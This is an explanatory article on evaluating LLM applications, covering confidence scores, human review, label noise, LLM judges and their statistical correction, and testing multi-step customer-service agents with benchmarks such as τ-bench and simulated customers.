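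Recent results are poor both for the confidence a model states and for confidence computed from token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 24 percentage points for stated confidence and 28 for token probabilities. Stated confidence also took very few values. On a set of film review phrases, the model used only eight, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half its answers.

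With so few values, there are few possible thresholds. The researchers reached 97.9% accuracy after setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers. The next threshold gave 98.7% accuracy but meant setting aside 39.7%. They got a finer-grained score by averaging the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. That score let them reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of answers. The method needs token probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

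Confidence scores are no better at picking out errors in documents. In *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), GPT-4o extracted fields from invoices and got about 27% of the fields wrong. The paper's confidence scores can be compared by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Token probabilities reached 0.71, stated confidence 0.69, and agreement between five repeated runs 0.74. Repeating the question helps little when a blurred scan or a confusing layout causes the error, because the model may misread the field the same way each time.

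Kumar then trained a score that combined the model's signals with the quality of the scan, the position of the text and a second reading of the page. It reached 0.93 on a test set of only 267 fields. Recalibrating this score against known results cut its average gap from 20 points to 3 but left AUROC almost unchanged. Recalibration can change a score of 95% to 80% when only 80% of the answers with that score are right, but it cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that group.

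### Sending uncertain items to people

A team with a useful confidence score can process high-scoring answers automatically and send the rest to people. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC tested this on three public collections of invoices and advertising orders. Their score combined a model's stated confidence with checks such as whether net amount plus tax equals the total, and whether a second model read the same value. With errors limited to 10% of automatically approved fields, they could approve 49% to 72% of all fields this way, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% using only the models' own confidence signals. One wrong field in ten is too many for paying invoices, so an accounts department would need a stricter limit and more human review.

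The threshold for human review again depends on costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies content moderation, pricing a review by the reviewer's time and an error by the revenue lost when customers leave. Its formula adds a cost for each missed error and also subtracts one for each error a reviewer catches, which counts the benefit of review twice and favours sending more items to people. More usefully, the model can label an item's evidence as inconclusive or the policy as unclear. Items with inconclusive evidence go to a senior reviewer, while those with an unclear policy show the team which rules to clarify. Some systems, such as the video moderation system in *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), pass hard items to a larger model instead of to a person.

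### When the labels are wrong

All these measurements assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose the retailer's staff recognise every urgent message but mark 1% of the non-urgent ones as urgent by mistake. That adds 9,900 mislabelled messages to the 10,000 that really are urgent. The classifier correctly marks nearly all of the mislabelled messages as non-urgent, but these count as misses, so its measured recall drops from 95% to 49%.

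Simple agreement between reviewers can hide this kind of problem. Imagine that two employees label the same 1,000 messages, each marks 10 as urgent, and they have only 5 in common. They agree on 99% of the messages, but mostly because nearly everything is non-urgent. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

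These two reviewers would agree about 98% of the time by chance, so their kappa is only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign of an unclear policy or poorly trained reviewers. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding of the policy.

Reviewers sometimes disagree with a label because they lack context. In the Bluesky audit, the researchers agreed with the service's labels on 91% of original posts but only 72% of replies, which they read without the rest of the conversation. Bluesky's moderators may have had that context, so some of the apparent false alarms could be the researchers' mistakes.

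Pinterest uses a majority vote of three reviewers to reduce random errors. Tian and colleagues found that this raised recall by 4.0 points over a single reviewer and lowered the false positive rate by 2.8 points. Dobi and colleagues later tested a majority vote of three LLM calls in two policy areas. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.8 points below a single human reviewer's in one area and 0.6 points below in the other. LLMs are therefore close to one ordinary reviewer on this task, but a human majority is still better.

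Extraction has its own labeling problems, because a field can contain a wrong value, omit a value given in the source, or contain an invented one. *Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding* (2026), which covers a catalogue of more than 30 million products, counted these errors separately and gave credit for correctly leaving a field empty. An LLM judge graded 20,000 products and people graded 500, and about 85% of the key attributes were correct. Strict comparison with a reference can also reject good answers. In tests with two models and four prompts, *Beyond Exact Match* (2026) found that the matching method affected scores more than the choice of model or prompt.

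### A prompted LLM or a small trained classifier?

The retailer could fine-tune a small model instead of using a large one, which means training it further on messages that staff have already labeled. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three small models of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were prompted but not fine-tuned. The F1 scores below are averaged over the categories and are for the best model of each kind, while the costs cover all the models tested.

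| Task | Fine-tuned F1 | Prompted F1 | Fine-tuned, cost per million | Prompted, cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| Film review phrases | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| News topics | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

The small models did about as well or better on three of the four tasks and cost far less to run. But they had between 25,000 and 560,000 labeled training examples, and the costs exclude labeling. None of the tasks involved a category as rare as urgent messages. If the retailer labeled 25,000 random messages, only about 250 would be urgent. Stronger LLMs have also come out since. A prompted LLM is therefore a reasonable way to start, and a fine-tuned model becomes more attractive as the retailer collects more labels.

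Content moderation results also favour fine-tuning. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites a study of 150,000 Reddit comments in which small fine-tuned models beat prompted LLMs by an average of 11.5% in accuracy and 25.7% in recall, though the larger models had higher precision.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the small fine-tuned model that Pinterest chose to judge its search results. Pinterest trained it on about 2.6 million pairs of queries and results that people had rated on a five-point scale. The model gave exactly the same rating as people in 73.7% of cases and was within one point in 91.7%. It can label 150,000 pairs in half an hour on a single graphics processor. A larger model, Llama-3-8B, was slightly more accurate but took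 six times as long and cost six times as much.

Cheap labels let the team use more queries and stratify them by topic and popularity. This reduced the smallest change in search quality that an experiment could reliably detect from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less, mostly because of stratification. The team still uses human ratings for experiments that change the relevance-ranking model, to avoid possible bias. LLM ratings can also serve as training data. In *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026), adding millions of them improved the ranking of App Store search results.

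### Languages and customer groups

An overall score can hide a serious weakness in one group. Suppose a tenth of the retailer's urgent messages are in German, and the classifier catches 70% of those but 98% of the rest. Its overall recall is still about 95%, but more than 60% of the urgent messages it misses are in German.

Wang and colleagues compared their model's scores for whole pages of search results with scores from human ratings in three countries. The correlation was 0.82 in the United States, but only 0.62 in France and 0.61 in Germany. Most of the training data was in English. The average error in France and Germany was still small, about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the error was even smaller for the difference between two versions of the search system. The team therefore considered the model good enough for experiments in both countries.

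That reasoning works for averages over many searches, but not for emergencies, where each miss matters. To measure recall in German, the retailer needs enough urgent German messages, but a random sample of 1,000 German messages would contain only about 10. The team can also stratify its sample by language and label more German messages that scored just below the threshold.

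## How are answers graded when many different answers are acceptable?

Each message to the urgency classifier has one correct label, but the support assistant can explain a refund correctly in many ways. "Your $40 will arrive by Friday" and "We've refunded the kettle, so expect the money within three working days" can both be right. A grader has to accept both when they are accurate, but reject a reply that promises the money by Friday if the bank needs until Monday. Anthropic's engineers recommend grading with code where possible, using an LLM judge where the task needs more flexibility, and using people sparingly, mainly to check the other graders.

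### From simple rules to human judgement

Code can check the simple rules that even a free-text reply has to follow, such as including a date, having working links and not naming a competitor. Like the database check on refunds, these checks need no human labels. The hamel.dev guide recommends testing each one with a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail.

When a question has a factual answer, the team can write a reference answer and compare the reply with it. Requiring the same wording is too strict, because "a month" may be as good as "30 days". Metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore measure how similar two texts are, but the hamel.dev guide advises against them for most applications. "You have 30 days to return the kettle" and "You have 13 days to return the kettle" are nearly identical as texts, but if the limit is 30 days, a customer given the second answer could miss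 out on a refund. A better method is to list the facts a good answer must contain and have an LLM judge check for each one.

Some qualities, such as clarity, can't be checked against a reference answer. For these, the team writes a **rubric**, a set of criteria for judging the reply. Teams also use rubrics to judge code quality. Anthropic's engineers suggest giving each criterion its own judge and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. The hamel.dev guide also recommends using one judge per type of failure and showing each judge only the parts of the trace it needs. A judge that checks for missed handovers has to see whether the customer asked for a person, but the text of the refund policy may only distract it.

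In a **pairwise comparison**, the grader sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. This suits a team that has to choose between two prompts and finds it easier to recognise the better reply than to define a good one. A version's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. A version can win 70% of its comparisons and still be bad if the other version is worse, so the team can't use a win rate to decide whether the assistant is ready for release.

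The remaining option is to have people grade the replies. The hamel.dev guide recommends that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final say, which avoids conflicting labels. Larger companies may need several graders, who should grade the same replies independently, measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, and discuss which part of the rubric caused each disagreement. The guide generally advises against outsourcing this work, because outsiders lack an experienced employee's unwritten knowledge.

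### Pass or fail, or a score out of five?

Many teams ask their graders for a score from 1 to 5, but the hamel.dev guide argues for pass or fail. Graders disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they tend to choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. Grading pass or fail forces the expert to decide what the reply had to achieve. The results are also easier to act on. A rise in average clarity from 3.2 to 3.7 doesn't show what improved for customers, but a drop in the number of replies missing a refund date does.

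Some evidence suggests that small differences in score are unreliable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals from 1 to 5. They took pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored differently and with strong confidence, then checked whether other researchers' scores put the two in the same order. For proposals on different questions, the others agreed 64% of the time when the gap was at least one point and 79% when it was at least two, compared with 50% for guessing. Large gaps are therefore informative, and a pass-or-fail verdict loses some of that information.

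This loss of information is the main objection to verdicts. Suppose one version of the assistant identifies the customer, finds the order and explains the policy, but fails to issue the refund, while another gives up at the first message. Both fail, although the first is much closer to working. Anthropic's engineers recommend partial credit for such tasks. The hamel.dev guide instead recommends splitting the task into several pass-or-fail checks, so that a team can record that a reply contains, for example, four of five expected facts. The two approaches are similar in practice, because a team can award partial credit by counting the checks a reply passes.

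The guide also says that a team needs more cases to detect a difference with a scale than with verdicts. This is doubtful as a general rule. If graders use a scale consistently, each score carries more information than a verdict, so the team needs fewer cases. This advantage disappears if their scores are erratic, which the team can check by having them grade some replies twice.

For managers who want a single number, the guide suggests reporting the share of replies that pass every check. The team should also keep each check's results so it can see which one caused a drop.

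### Building a judge from an expert's verdicts

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an earlier guide on the same site, explains how to build an LLM judge from one expert's judgement. The expert reads real interactions, gives each a pass or fail, and writes a critique explaining why. The critique should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, so "Unhelpful" is too short. A better critique would be "The reply gives the return deadline for opened goods, but the customer said the box was still sealed", which states what went wrong and which fact mattered.

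The team puts some of these examples in the judge's prompt and instructs it to write a critique before giving its verdict. It then runs the judge on other examples that the expert has labeled and looks at where the two disagree. Some disagreements occur because the instructions are vague or the judge lacks information that the expert had. The hamel.dev guide recommends reading a few disagreements by hand before using software to rewrite the prompt, since a better prompt can't fix a wrong label.

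The earlier guide describes how this worked at Honeycomb, a company whose software helps engineers monitor their systems. Its Query Assistant turned plain-language questions into database queries. When a user asked for the slowest trace, the assistant wrote a query that returned the longest duration over time but did not identify the trace. The expert, Phillip Carter, marked the query as a fail and explained why. After three rounds of changes to the prompt, the judge's verdicts matched Carter's on more than 90% of queries. Carter also realised from the judge's critiques that he had been inconsistent about certain unusual cases.

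### Measuring how often the judge is right

A judge can overfit, meaning it does well on the examples its developers used to improve it but badly on new ones. To guard against this, teams divide the labeled examples into three sets. The hamel.dev guide recommends 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. Of these, 10 to 20% can appear in the judge's prompt. Another 40 to 45% form the development set, which the team uses to compare versions of the judge. The remaining 40 to 45% form the test set, which the team doesn't use until it has finished making changes. If the judge does much worse on the test set than in development and the team revises the judge, it needs a new test set for the final check.

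Like the classifier's accuracy, a judge's agreement rate with the expert can be high even if the judge catches no failures. Only 11 of the retailer's 100 conversations contained a wrong return deadline, so a judge that passed everything would agree with the expert on 89% of them. Honeycomb could use the agreement rate because about half of its examples were failures.

As with the classifier, the team should measure the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR) instead. Here a "positive" is a reply that the expert passes, so the TPR is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and the TNR is the share of bad replies that it fails. The judge that passes everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. (The hamel.dev guide treats an error as the positive, which swaps the two names.)

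The guide recommends 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both the development set and the test set, because one rate is measured only on passes and the other only on failures. Even samples of this size leave a lot of uncertainty. If the test set has 40 bad replies and the judge catches 32, the measured TNR is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%.

### Known biases

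Some of a judge's errors are systematic. In a pairwise comparison, a judge may favour the first answer or the second because of its position. Baig and colleagues asked models how likely each of two research proposals was to be the better one, and found that swapping the order changed the probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. This removes the direct advantage of position, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate after averaging.

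Judges can also favour long answers. To address this, researchers published a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a public benchmark graded by a language model, in 2024. The retailer's team can test its own judge by padding some replies with harmless sentences and counting how many verdicts change.

A third concern is that a model may favor its own outputs. The hamel.dev guide acknowledges research showing this bias but says that using the same model for the assistant and the judge is usually fine. It puts more weight on whether the judge agrees with people on a narrow pass-or-fail question. Belonging to the same family as the judge doesn't always help a model's score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Gemma 4 to grade answers to biology questions from an older Gemma model and a Qwen model. The judge's verdicts put the older Gemma 11.5 points behind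 Qwen, when it was actually 4.8 points ahead.

Judges may reward the wrong quality even when the rubric warns against it. In TASTE, each proposal answered a motivating question, and the rubric told graders not to focus on how well it did so. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that how well they answered it had driven the choice 42% of the time. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but this was measured on only 18 pairs. Similarly, a judge meant to check a reply against the refund policy might pass it because it addresses everything in the customer's message.

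### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the judge grades one day's 20,000 conversations and passes 80% of them. Its TPR is 90% and its TNR is 80%. The replies it passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that it failed to catch:

observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR)

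The team knows everything except the true rate, so it can solve for it:

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the assistant, this is (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.70, or about 86%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Pinterest uses the same correction for rule-breaking content, though it is written here with the true negative rate instead of the false positive rate.

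The uncorrected score is too low here because most replies are good, so the judge wrongly rejects more replies than it wrongly passes. With this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out when 67% of replies are good, and below that point the uncorrected score is too high. The judge's errors also make improvements look smaller than they are. If the true rate rises from 60% to 90%, the observed rate rises only from 62% to 83%.

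The corrected 86% is itself uncertain, because the team has only estimated TPR and TNR from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small adjustments, they calculate the variance of the corrected rate as:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/b + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/g] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

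Here p is the observed rate, t is the corrected rate, and n is the number of conversations the judge graded. The expert labeled g replies as good and b as bad.

If the expert labeled 100 good replies and 100 bad ones, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 95%. A team that treated TPR and TNR as exact would report 86% plus or minus 0.8 points, which is far too precise. Having the judge grade more conversations would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Changing the mix of labels would help more. Most replies are good, so the result depends mainly on TPR, and Lee and colleagues' method would have the expert label about 150 good replies and 50 bad ones. This would reduce the margin from about 8 points to 7.

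Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 200 human labels and a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate where the judge's errors canceled out.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, measures how well the judge separates good replies from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. The closer it is to zero, the more the formula magnifies small errors. With a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 50%, an observed rate of 55% gives a corrected rate of 50%, but an observed rate of 56% gives 60%. The formula can also give impossible results. For the retailer's judge, any observed rate above 90% gives a corrected rate above 100%. A result far outside the 0–100% range suggests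 that the judge's error rates have changed since the team measured them.

The error rates may also differ between the systems that a team wants to compare. A judge that recognises errors in the old prompt's short replies may miss them in a new prompt's longer ones. Fiedler shows how badly this can go, again with the biology questions but with a different judge, Mistral Large. For Qwen's answers, TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38, but for Gemma's it was only 0.09. Gemma was really 4.8 points better:

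| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the result worse, and the true value was well outside its interval. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler chose biology as an example of failure, so most comparisons should go better. But on mathematics questions, the shared correction also wrongly found a difference between two practically tied models, even though the judge's measured error rates did not clearly differ between them. A team that compares two prompts should therefore label some replies from each and report TPR and TNR for both.

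### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

The team could also skip the judge, have the expert label 200 random conversations, and report the share that pass. If the true rate is 86%, the margin is about 5 points, compared with 7 or 8 points if the same number of labels is used to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better. If TPR and TNR are equal, both have to be above about 85%, and just above that level the corrected judge does better only when the true pass rate is near 50%. With both at 90%, it does better for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough, but on AlpacaEval even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was.

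**Prediction-powered inference** combines the expert's labels with the judge's grades. The expert labels a random sample of conversations, and the judge grades that sample and a much larger set. Suppose the expert passes 86% of the 200 conversations in the sample, while the judge passes 81% of those and 80% of the day's 20,000. The judge's pass rate on the sample was 5 points below the expert's, so the team adds 5 points to the larger set's 80% and gets 85%.

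A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge only as much influence as it deserves:

estimate = expert's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the expert's. If the two were unrelated, λ would be zero and the estimate would use only the expert's labels. For the retailer's judge, λ is about 0.54, so the estimate is 86 + 0.54 × (80 − 81), or about 85.5%. The margin of error is a little under 4 points, about what the team would get from 320 expert labels and no judge, so the judge saves the expert about 120 labels.

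This method requires the labeled sample to have the same mix of good and bad replies as the day's conversations. With the earlier set of 100 good and 100 bad replies, the expert would pass 50% and the judge 55%, so this method would subtract 5 points and report 75%, far below the true 86%. The correction formula still works with such a set if the judge's error rates stay the same, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer the formula when the labels come from an older or deliberately unbalanced collection.

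Fiedler's results favour PPI++ when the team can label a random sample from each system. On the mathematics questions, its intervals included the true difference. On biology, it correctly ranked Gemma higher but estimated the lead at 14.9 points when it was actually 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not include the true difference. No method could correct for a judge that barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

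### Have LLM judges caught up with human graders?

On narrow questions, the best LLM judges come close to human graders. Honeycomb's judge matched its expert on more than 90% of queries, and Pinterest's LLM labels were nearly as good as those of a single ordinary reviewer. The hamel.dev guide reports that repeatedly adjusting a judge usually gets it to agree with people on a well-defined pass-or-fail question. This is based on experience with clients and students, not a controlled study, but Pinterest's results are consistent with it.

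TASTE tests a harder judgement, which is whether a model can pick the research proposal an expert prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time. The other models did so between about 41% and just over 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The estimate for human researchers was 77%.

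The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The human figure was calculated in an unusual way, since the score for each proposal could come from a different researcher. A more typical comparison gave 83%, but covered only 50 of the pairs. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse than chance on the other 18.

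General ability doesn't guarantee good judgement on a specialised question. Baig and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More thinking did help Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. A more serious problem is that before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts on cases that at least one of them found clear, and nobody yet knows whether the proposals they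 preferred would lead to better research.

The support assistant's team has a better-defined task than the researchers did. The team can check whether a reply states the correct deadline against the company's policy, and 200 labels are enough to show roughly how far to trust a judge on that question. But deciding whether it is safe to keep using a bicycle battery that gets warm takes someone who knows batteries. Until a judge's grades have matched that person's on a test set of such replies, a passing grade is weak evidence that the advice is safe.

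## How is an application with several steps evaluated?

The retailer's support assistant handles a typical refund in five steps, from confirming who the customer is to writing the reply. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all five succeed in 77% of conversations (0.95⁵). With ten steps, the figure drops to 60%. For all five to succeed 95% of the time, each one has to succeed about 99% of the time.

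In practice, the steps are not independent. A vague message such as "the thing I bought is broken" makes it harder both to find the order and to choose the right policy, so failures at different steps tend to occur in the same conversations. If the failures always coincided, the assistant would succeed in 95% of conversations, and if no two ever coincided, it would succeed in 75%. One mistake can also cause the next. *τ³-Bench* (2026), published by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, includes tests of voice agents in which an agent that misheard a name or email address could not confirm the caller's identity, and everything after that failed. Other mistakes do no harm, because the assistant gets an error message from the order database and tries again. The team therefore has to measure the success of whole conversations directly.

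### Testing the whole and testing the steps

The hamel.dev guide recommends starting with end-to-end tests, which check only whether the customer got what they needed. It then recommends testing individual steps for the kinds of request that fail most often. For a tool call, it suggests checking the tool's name, the arguments, the response and the resulting state separately. At the retailer, that means checking that the assistant chose the refund tool, passed the right order number and amount, received a success message and left one refund in the database.

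In a step-level test, the team supplies the correct input, such as the right order and policy passage, so a failure can't come from a mistake in an earlier step. But every step can pass its own test while the product fails. If the order lookup returns prices in cents and the refund tool expects dollars, only a test that runs both together will reveal the problem.

Teams can often shorten a test once they have found a failure. If the assistant gives the wrong return deadline in its fourth reply, the guide suggests asking for the deadline in a single message. If the answer is still wrong, the earlier conversation isn't the cause, and the team can use that message as its test case.

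### Did the search fail, or the answer?

Many applications search a collection of documents and have a model write an answer from what they find, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). **Recall at k** measures the search as the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first k results. **Groundedness** measures whether the retrieved passages support each claim in the answer.

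Suppose a customer asks, "Can I still return a kettle I opened three weeks ago?" The correct answer is no, and it depends on two passages. One gives the general limit of 30 days, and the other limits opened kitchen appliances to 14 days. The search returns five passages, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The two measures help to show why:

| The assistant's reply | Recall at 5 | Do the passages support it? | Where the fault lies |
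|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you have 30 days" | 50%, the 14-day rule is missing | Yes | Search |
| "Yes, you have 60 days" | 100% | No | Writing |
| "Yes, you have 30 days" | 100% | Yes, the general rule does | Writing, which ignored the exception |

In the third case, both scores are perfect but the customer still gets a wrong answer, so the team also has to check that the reply includes the required fact, here the 14-day limit. An LLM judge can check both this and groundedness.

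To measure recall, the team needs questions paired with their relevant passages. The hamel.dev guide suggests having a model take a fact from each passage and write a question that the fact answers. This saves labeling, but the questions are likely to share the passage's wording, which makes them easier to match than questions customers write. Retrieving more passages also raises recall, but it gives the model more irrelevant text to read.

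Another way to locate the fault is to skip the search and give the model the right documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) describes this experiment on τ-Banking, a test in which an agent serves a simulated bank's customers using 698 documents. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. GPT-5.2, the best model when the test came out in March 2026, completed 25.5% of the tasks. With the relevant documents supplied, the highest score was about 40%. Perfect search would therefore have added only about 15 completed tasks in 100, and about 60 would still have failed because the agent misapplied the documents or took the wrong actions. Better results also didn't require more searching, since the later GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks with fewer than half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2.

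### Counting the first failure

For longer runs, the hamel.dev guide recommends a transition failure matrix. For each failing trace, a reviewer records the last step that succeeded and the first that failed. In the guide's example, an agent that queries a database failed 12 times between writing a query and running it, but only twice between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry.

Suppose the retailer's team grades 1,000 conversations from end to end and reads the 110 that failed. With imaginary numbers, and written as a list instead of a grid, the matrix might be:

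| Last step that went right | First step that went wrong | Failures | Conversations that got this far | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Identify the customer | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Identify the customer | Find the order | 20 | 990 | 2% |
| Find the order | Retrieve the policy | 40 | 970 | 4% |
| Retrieve the policy | Issue the refund | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| Retrieve the policy | Write the reply | 20 | 830 | 2% |
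| Issue the refund | Write the reply | 5 | 85 | 6% |

Policy retrieval is the obvious step to fix first because it causes the most failures, though the refund step is much less reliable. The refund step's count is low only because few customers ask for a refund. The matrix in the guide contains only counts, so a team has to add the last two columns to compare the steps' reliability. Fixing retrieval won't make all 40 conversations succeed, since some will fail at a later step.

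### Grading by the final state

A refund conversation can go well in many ways, but all of them should leave the database in the same state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that therefore checks the database at the end of each conversation. It has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing the database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

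In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent should return the bottle and change nothing else. The score is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

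score = database matches the correct final state × replies contain the required information

The required information here is the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The method works only if each task has a single correct final state. To find ambiguous instructions, the researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined the ones the agent rarely or never completed. The retailer's team can build its kettle case the same way if every trial starts with a fresh copy of the database. Otherwise, a refund left over from one trial could make the next trial pass.

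Because the score is the product of two checks, a run that fails either one scores zero. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard for the airline tasks includes a run in which GPT-4o mini correctly downgraded five reservations but scored zero because it told the customer that this saved $14,965 instead of $23,553. An answer of "$23,552.50" would also have failed, because the grader checks for the exact text "23553".

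Some benchmarks give partial credit. Artificial Analysis' AutomationBench-AA, listed on the company's *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, scores the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking a safety rule. But such an average can hide a serious failure. At the retailer, 80% could mean that the assistant completed four out of five steps in every conversation and no customer got their money.

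Customers and the database check can disagree about whether an agent succeeded. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench and asked them afterwards whether the agent had succeeded. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Errors in the benchmark's tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A customer may also be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids, or fail to notice that the agent changed the wrong order. The retailer therefore needs both the database check and some measure of what customers think.

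### Simulated customers

A team can't hire people to hold hundreds of conversations after every change to a prompt, so it has a language model play the customer. Simulated customers tend to make the test too easy. The agent that Zhou and colleagues tested completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models they tried as customers, reaching 77.8% with some of them. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer details such as order numbers, which an agent often has to ask real customers for.

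Telling the simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt based on their findings. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgrades its simulator along with its assistant could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the assistant.

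Seshadri and colleagues also had people from four countries attempt 18 of the tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal that gap. They also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, but this is less convincing because they defined the hardest tasks as those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs. Some tasks would be in that group by bad luck, and the agent would do better on them in any new test.

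Giving the simulated customer tools can make its behavior more reliable. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support tasks in which the customer has a simulated phone and can, for example, turn off airplane mode when the agent asks. The phone's actual state limits what the customer can report. The simulator's error rate was 16% on these tasks, compared with 40% on the shop tasks. When the agent could operate the phone itself, its success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than when it had to guide the customer, so communication accounted for much of the difficulty.

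For the retailer, a sensible compromise from Zhou and colleagues is to compare versions with simulated customers, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and check whether the versions rank in the same order. Another option, from the hamel.dev guide, is to take a real conversation up to the customer's latest message and grade only the assistant's next reply. The customer's messages are real, but the earlier replies come from the old version of the assistant, so the test can't show whether the new version would have avoided a problem that arose earlier in the conversation.

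### Current scores

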